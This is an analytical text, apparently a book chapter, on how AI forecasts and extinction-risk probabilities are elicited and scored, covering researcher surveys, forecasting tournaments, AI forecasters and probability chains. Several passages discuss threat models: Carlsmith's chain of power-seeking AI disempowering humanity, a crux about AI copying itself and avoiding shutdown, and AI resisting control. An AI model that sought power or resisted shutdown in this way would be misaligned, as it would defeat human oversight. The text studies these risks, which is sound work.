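The forecast behind AI 2027 depended partly on numbers that Lifland and Jurkovic chose by judgement, and almost every forecast about AI needs some such judgements. Elicitation means collecting them in an organised way. The organisers must decide whom to ask, how to word the questions, and how to reward, combine and score the answers. These decisions can greatly change the results.

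*Thousands of AI Authors*, a 2023 survey, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question before an event on the subject, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. People who go to such an event probably worry about AI already, which may explain much of the gap. It is not known how much is due to other differences: the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered bands to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later.

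### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run this series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

The surveys include two questions about when machines will outperform people at all work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

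Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which may differ from a typical respondent's view. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI will probably arrive later.

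AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the results in the last row:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
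| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates are so far apart. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of one job that is very hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date. Quoting 2047 as the researchers' forecast requires a reason for preferring it to 2116.

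The form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and filled in the years, while the other half received fixed years and filled in the probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied an even chance within 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still looks real, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years that remained in 2023 until the date given by the combined 2022 forecast. The surveys are better evidence of a shift towards earlier forecasts than of when HLMI will arrive.

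Wording also affects the answers about extinction. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 47% put it at 10% or more. Others gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and 51% put it at 10% or more. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. The four-point difference may be due to chance, but consistent respondents should have given the narrower outcome lower probabilities.

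According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer questions like this with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to make 10% the median.

AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate does not by itself bias a survey, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, but they could not compare people by how worried they were about AI. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish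 less at the venues it sampled from. The respondents answered two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model with a one-hour time horizon in METR's January table, so their answers were already old when they were published.

The shortage of company researchers probably affects the result. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they see models before release, but they also work among people who expect fast progress, and many own shares whose value depends on it. A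 sample with more of them would probably have given earlier dates, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents typically spend a few minutes on each question and have no incentive to do better. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more of participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast in four stages: alone, in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, in mixed teams, and finally after reading another mixed team's arguments. The Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

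As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe of some kind would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Grace and colleagues list the medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
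|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar people. They do not measure how unsure each person was, so a narrow interval does not mean that the group knows the answer.

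The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. This is a guess, but with half the experts gone, their median forecast may reflect the views of those who stayed more than the views of the field.

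The same discussion cites a separate survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Percentages seem to draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already formed a view. That is reasonable, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

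Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading one another. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments and often waited a week or more for a reply. One had forgotten the details by the time a reply came and had to rely on notes. The participants' failure to converge could reflect deep disagreement or just a poor format for argument.

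### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
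| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the misses are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If the results always occurred together or not at all, the superforecasters' probability for the whole set could be as high as 2.3%.

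The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement among forecasting researchers about how to interpret such misses. Some think that even good forecasters must be wrong sometimes, that on AI they were wrong about many linked questions at once, and that they should do better in future. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly does not suit AI. In most fields this method beats reasoning from a big idea, but in AI, reasoning from the idea that more computing power brings more ability has worked well. Four linked questions are not enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

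Participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress.

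Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that kept moving as before, which suited these algorithms. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extension. Combining forecasts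 works because some people guess too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels, but it cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for existential safety. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, neither the most nor the least accurate group consistently thought extinction more likely.

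The tournament does not support the simple argument for believing the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the AI experts' 3%. That argument assumes that superforecasters are the most accurate people on questions that can be checked, and that their accuracy probably carries over to other questions. But experts were as accurate as the superforecasters in the experts' own fields, and the more accurate people in the tournament did not lean towards low estimates. People who are worried about AI cannot claim that more accurate forecasters tend to agree with them either.

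The result leaves open whether forecasting skill helps people estimate extinction risk. If two people differ only slightly in skill, 38 questions will often rank them in the wrong order, and this noise would hide a modest correlation. Still, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a later survey of one-year forecasts, similarly finds that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. So far, short-range accuracy has not shown whose forecasts to trust about when HLMI will arrive or how great the extinction risk is.

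### Reciprocal scoring

Paying forecasters for accuracy can't motivate them to think hard today about the chance of extinction by 2100, because the payment would come too late. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with another group's forecast. The organiser recruits two groups of capable forecasters and keeps them apart. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer the prediction is. If a person predicts r and the other group's median is m, the penalty can be (r − m)², like a Brier score with m in place of the outcome. Everyone can receive a score within days.

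The method relies on what people expect of the other group. Suppose Anna believes its members are competent, have the same evidence as she does and are also trying hard. Her best guess about their answer is then whatever she would conclude from studying the evidence carefully. So she has a reason to do that work, and no reason to exaggerate to make a point.

However, if Anna knows something that the others do not, reciprocal scoring rewards her for leaving it out. She may have good reasons to put a risk at 10%, but if she expects the other group to say 1%, she will score best by answering 1%. The method also rewards shared mistakes. Two groups that both thought an AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad would have predicted each other well and earned high scores.

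The tournament paid bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, partly to test whether skill at this is an early sign of long-range accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who did it best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is some evidence for the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, which remains unproven. Another possible explanation is that people with alarming views tend to overestimate how many others share them. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030 and may help distinguish these explanations.

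Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, published in 2025, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any software engineer and compressing years of research into weeks. The experts had instead predicted what share of their panel would say in 2030 that this scenario most closely matched reality. An expert who answered 23% might be sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, and so think it almost impossible that most would. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The Institute corrected the wording after critics, including titotal, pointed this out.

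### The adversarial collaboration

After the tournament failed to bring people's views closer together, the Institute ran a 2023 project in which a smaller group of skeptics and people concerned about AI had more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither side moved far. The skeptics' median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

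Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two sides talked by video as well as in writing, and each could summarise the other's arguments well.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. To measure one, a person states the probability of the crux event C and the probability of catastrophe U with and without it. The numbers must satisfy

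P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25% and who gives some encouraging event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must be 25%, because a participant who expected the news to raise or lower their estimate on average should have changed it already. Two people can still expect their estimates to end up closer together if the news that raises the lower estimate would not raise the higher one as much.

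One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics had little faith in theoretical arguments for such dangers but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

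The rest seems to come from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Results due by 2030 can do little to refute either starting point, because neither is a forecast about 2030.

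The gap may matter less for policy than it seems. Many of the skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying the same way as to a 25% chance.

### A standing panel

AI changes so fast that a single survey is soon out of date, so the Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP puts new questions to the same experts about once a month and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the panel's forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

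The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a forecasting round in April and May 2026. One question was when an AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tests. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question, the reverse of 2022, so they may have learned from their earlier errors.

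All three groups also predicted what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which has an 80% horizon of 4 hours in the chart that Naam reproduces. That exceeded every group's median with nearly eight months of the year left. METR's measurements for that model are uncertain, and one early miss proves little about calibration, but it was an underestimate, like the misses of 2022.

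### AI systems as forecasters

The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Until recently, AI forecasts were clearly worse. But in July 2026 the Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of both on an evolving set of questions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest held several times a year, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

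de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that "parity" here means that the scores are statistically indistinguishable. This is weaker than showing that they are equal, because a small difference can go unnoticed until enough questions have resolved. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts and had argued a year earlier that machines could not compete. He now thinks they are close, mainly because they can do a week of human research in half an hour, such as reading election results in Amharic. He also says that they sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident. The Metaculus Cup is less stringent evidence, since its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world.

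The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to use AI systems to forecast the largest risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that shows the median of four leading models' forecasts. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, so these are not probabilities of extinction.

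LEAP's experts, answering a similar question in May and June, gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The two sets of figures also differ in when they place the danger. Dividing each period's risk, assuming no catastrophe before it, by the length of the period gives these rough yearly averages:

| Period | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2030 | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.28% | 0.09% |
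| 2051 to 2100 | 0.13% | 0.06% |

The experts' answers imply a nearly constant risk, while the models' answers imply a risk that more than doubles after 2030 and falls by half after 2050. These patterns would suggest different precautions. But the medians come from several forecasters and may not describe a single consistent view. They may also reflect people's trouble adding up risk over time, which the models could have learned from human writing.

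The four models behind the median are also not fully independent. At launch, they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Models that learn from much of the same text, including published forecasts of AI risk, are likely to share errors. Even so, the four estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for Astra. With so few models, replacing one could change the median considerably.

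The definition of a catastrophe matters even more than the choice of forecaster. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%. Those probabilities are at least twenty times as high as the ones from AIRO's models, but the panel used a much broader definition. It included anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. AIRO's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. One large cyberattack could meet the panel's financial threshold without killing anyone.

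### Rare, distant, conditional and causal questions

A good score on ForecastBench or in the Metaculus Cup shows skill at forecasting questions that resolve soon and mostly concern outcomes that are neither very rare nor very strange. Questions about existential safety usually resolve later, concern very rare or very strange outcomes, or both.

Forecasters get very little feedback on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.47% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose real chance is 2%. There is a 13% chance that none of them will happen, and the forecaster's record will then look excellent. If 0.47% were right, the chance of no disasters would be 62%. Seeing no disasters is therefore only about five times as likely when the forecast is right as when it is too low by a factor of four. In practice, forecasters cannot be tested on a hundred disasters as large as AIRO's, and such disasters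 are not independent of each other.

The forecasts of border changes that Tetlock and colleagues scored show that forecasting further ahead is a separate problem. Each round of the Metaculus Cup lasts only about four months. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this. Forecasts of AI itself may also need separate treatment. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. According to researchers at the Institute, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress just produces higher numbers on every question about AI, without any reasoning about what fast progress would imply.

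Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. AIRO includes some conditional forecasts. Its models forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 167 to 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. It is hard to know how far to trust this result. In the Institute's testing about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

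Even a perfect conditional forecast may not say what a policy would do. Suppose that there are two equally likely futures, one dangerous and one fairly safe, and that a strict AI law halves the risk in both. Because frightening incidents persuade politicians to act, the law passes in 80% of the dangerous futures and only 20% of the safe ones:

| Future | Law passes | Catastrophe with the law | Catastrophe without it |
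|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Fairly safe | 20% | 0.5% | 1% |

The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1% if the law passes and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% if it does not. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a reader who took them as advice would oppose a law that halves the risk. The law looks bad because it mostly passes when there is already trouble. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is ambiguous in the same way, because whatever produces a high capability score, such as a race between companies, could also raise the risk in other ways.

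A causal forecast has to compare the same future with and without the law. One way to approximate this is to make the forecast conditional on the other important circumstances too, such as whether there has already been a serious incident. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so for fairly little money. The answer would still depend on somebody having listed the circumstances that matter.

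Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can observe the effect that a forecaster had to predict. The game is much simpler than the world, but it may show whether an AI that makes good ordinary forecasts does worse at predicting effects. For long-range forecasts, Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to predict what came next. Such a hindcast would let researchers score forecasts covering decades without waiting for them, but the test would be fair only if the AI retained no trace of the later events.

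## Putting a probability on human extinction

Anyone who publishes a probability of human extinction should be able to explain to a sceptic where it came from. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026, identifies only three possible sources. Induction uses how often similar events have happened, deduction uses a model of how the event would come about, and subjective estimation uses the forecaster's judgement, perhaps backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these can give a reliable probability of extinction from AI. They are mostly right, but deduction can be useful even when the final figure can't be trusted.

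### Counting past cases

Critch and Krueger used Laplace's law of succession to get an upper bound of 0.98% on the risk of human extinction from natural causes in the next century, based on 100 past centuries without extinction. Under this rule, if an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This is the average value of the true chance after taking the record into account, assuming every possible value was equally likely beforehand.

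The rule requires no theory of asteroids or volcanoes, but someone has to choose which trials to count. Counting years instead of centuries makes almost no difference, since 10,000 years without extinction imply a 0.99% chance of extinction over the next hundred. The starting point matters much more. If the count starts when *Homo sapiens* appeared, roughly 300,000 years ago, 3,000 centuries without extinction imply a chance of 1/3,002, or about 0.03%, for the next century.

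For a new technology, there are no relevant trials. If we count only centuries in which machines more capable than humans existed, n is zero and the rule gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 50%. It would give the same probability of human extinction from a new kind of toaster. Including the earlier centuries brings the figure back to 1%, but only by assuming that the machines make no difference to the risk.

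The historical record is also biased towards survival. If the true risk of extinction were 5% a century, only about 0.6% of civilisations would last 100 centuries, but people in all of those would see an unbroken record, apply Laplace's rule and estimate the risk at about 1% a century.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this problem affected a real safety assessment. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself, or might set off a collapse of empty space. One reassuring argument was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, and the Earth and Moon are still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that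 observers on any surviving planet could make the same argument, however rare such planets were. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form. If these disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected estimate of the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

People survive smaller disasters and can record them, so forecasters can sometimes extrapolate from them. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extend the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to much larger impacts. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be for its dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities of this kind because asteroids are a purely physical system. AI incidents are harder to extrapolate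 from because companies keep replacing the systems involved and people respond to incidents by changing their precautions.

Past cases need not be identical to the one being forecast. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Philip Tetlock defends this approach even for events that look unique. For example, no country had left the eurozone as of 2015, but forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

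Tetlock's reply shows that a forecaster can nearly always find a reference class, but different classes can give very different probabilities. For extinction from AI, proposed classes include animal extinctions, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. The choice matters because most species that have ever lived are extinct, while no industrial accident has come close to ending humanity. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk also reasoned from different past cases.

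Narayanan and Kapoor say these classes provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past cases can give qualitative insights. But a forecaster who wants a number from those cases must judge how closely AI resembles them, and that judgement largely determines the number.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to deduce a probability. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or political strategy), and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve.

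Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to rate the same premises, first on their own and then as a team. The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. The "so far" columns show the running product of each set.

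| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
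| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He thinks there will be strong incentives because planning is useful for so many tasks, but he gives a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He gives only a 40% chance that safety will be much harder, because tests may reveal many problems before release. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control. He therefore thinks people might well recover after the fourth premise comes true.

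The product is very sensitive to these judgements. Raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%, a nearly eightfold difference. Few people could say with confidence whether they were 65% or 75% sure of one of these premises. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

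The superforecasters rated the first three premises higher than Carlsmith did, putting the chance that developers will be tempted to use dangerous systems at 42%, twice his figure. But they gave the last three premises a combined probability of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They disagree with him almost entirely about whether people would contain the damage and how bad it would be if they did not.

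Part of the disagreement is ethical. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says that whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe is largely a philosophical question. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the probability that all six premises were true, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. The two figures can be consistent, because a group's medians for each premise need not multiply to its median for the whole chain. But the superforecasters' estimate does depend on whether Good Judgment asks about the premises together or separately. They also put the chance of an existential catastrophe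 from out-of-control AGI at 6% by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. That figure covers a longer period and more kinds of catastrophe.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower numbers should make him less confident.

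### How a chain can mislead

People who multiply probabilities often treat linked steps as if they were independent. Suppose that controlling AI turns out to be either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. On average each step has a 50% chance, so someone who ignores the link will calculate 0.5⁵ = 3%. The correct answer is

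0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 30%

because each step that happens is evidence that control is hard. Once the first step has happened, the second has an 82% chance. Carlsmith's method allows for this by making every premise conditional on the earlier ones, but he warns that people may find it difficult to imagine having really learned that those premises were true. A link can also make later steps less likely. He expects smaller AI failures to alarm governments and companies, and their response could prevent larger ones.

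A forecast can also be too low because the chain describes only one route to the outcome. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system without all three of Carlsmith's properties might seek power. Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power. Three more independent routes, each with a 2% chance, would raise a 5% risk to about 11% (1 − 0.95 × 0.98³).

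An outcome such as "AI takes over" can seem too probable when people judge it as a whole and overlook how much has to happen first. Dividing it into many steps can lead to the opposite error. If people hesitate to give any step more than 90%, they will put the combined probability of ten nearly certain steps at only 35%.

Carlsmith tested this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this ruled out bias, since he was already used to the longer version. He also worries that most of the people he talks to about AI are concerned about it, and that any story this specific is likely to be wrong in ways nobody has discussed. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a reply that Carlsmith answered point by point, instead calls 5% "much too low", while agreeing that the risk is at least that high.

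### What would have to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with humanity's survival and ask how it could come about. They find four main possibilities and a difficulty with each:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But companies are spending huge sums to overcome them, and progress has been rapid.
- Humanity bans the research. But every country would have to agree, and each has something to gain from carrying on.
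- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for resources, or object to people's plans to control them.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable this oversight has to be.

They compare these possibilities to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. To estimate the risk, they take each layer's chance of failing, given that all the earlier layers have failed, and multiply these chances together. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. To keep the risk below 1% with four equally reliable layers, each must have a more than 68% chance of working.

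The arithmetic resembles Carlsmith's, since a catastrophe still requires several things to happen together. The main difference is that anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say how, whereas a critic can reject Carlsmith's argument by doubting one premise. A worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years may then seem at least as speculative as an AI takeover. Asking how humanity would survive is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger without giving reasons, but it doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. A sceptic can still ask for evidence that extremely powerful AI is coming before explaining how people would survive it.

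The result also depends on whether one working layer is enough. Suppose there are four independent safeguards, each with an 80% chance of working. The risk is 0.2⁴ = 0.16% if any one of them can save humanity, but 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% if humanity needs all four. Cappelen and colleagues treat their layers as alternatives, but they consider survival over a few thousand years, and some of the layers have to keep working for a very long time. If oversight had a 99.9% chance of catching every dangerous system in a given year, independently of other years, it would have only a 37% chance of doing so for a thousand years in a row.

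Their risk estimates are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction because their definition of failing to survive also includes near-extinction and a future in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculation can be correct and still give the wrong probability if the argument behind it is unsound. Ord and colleagues propose a correction. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

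P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

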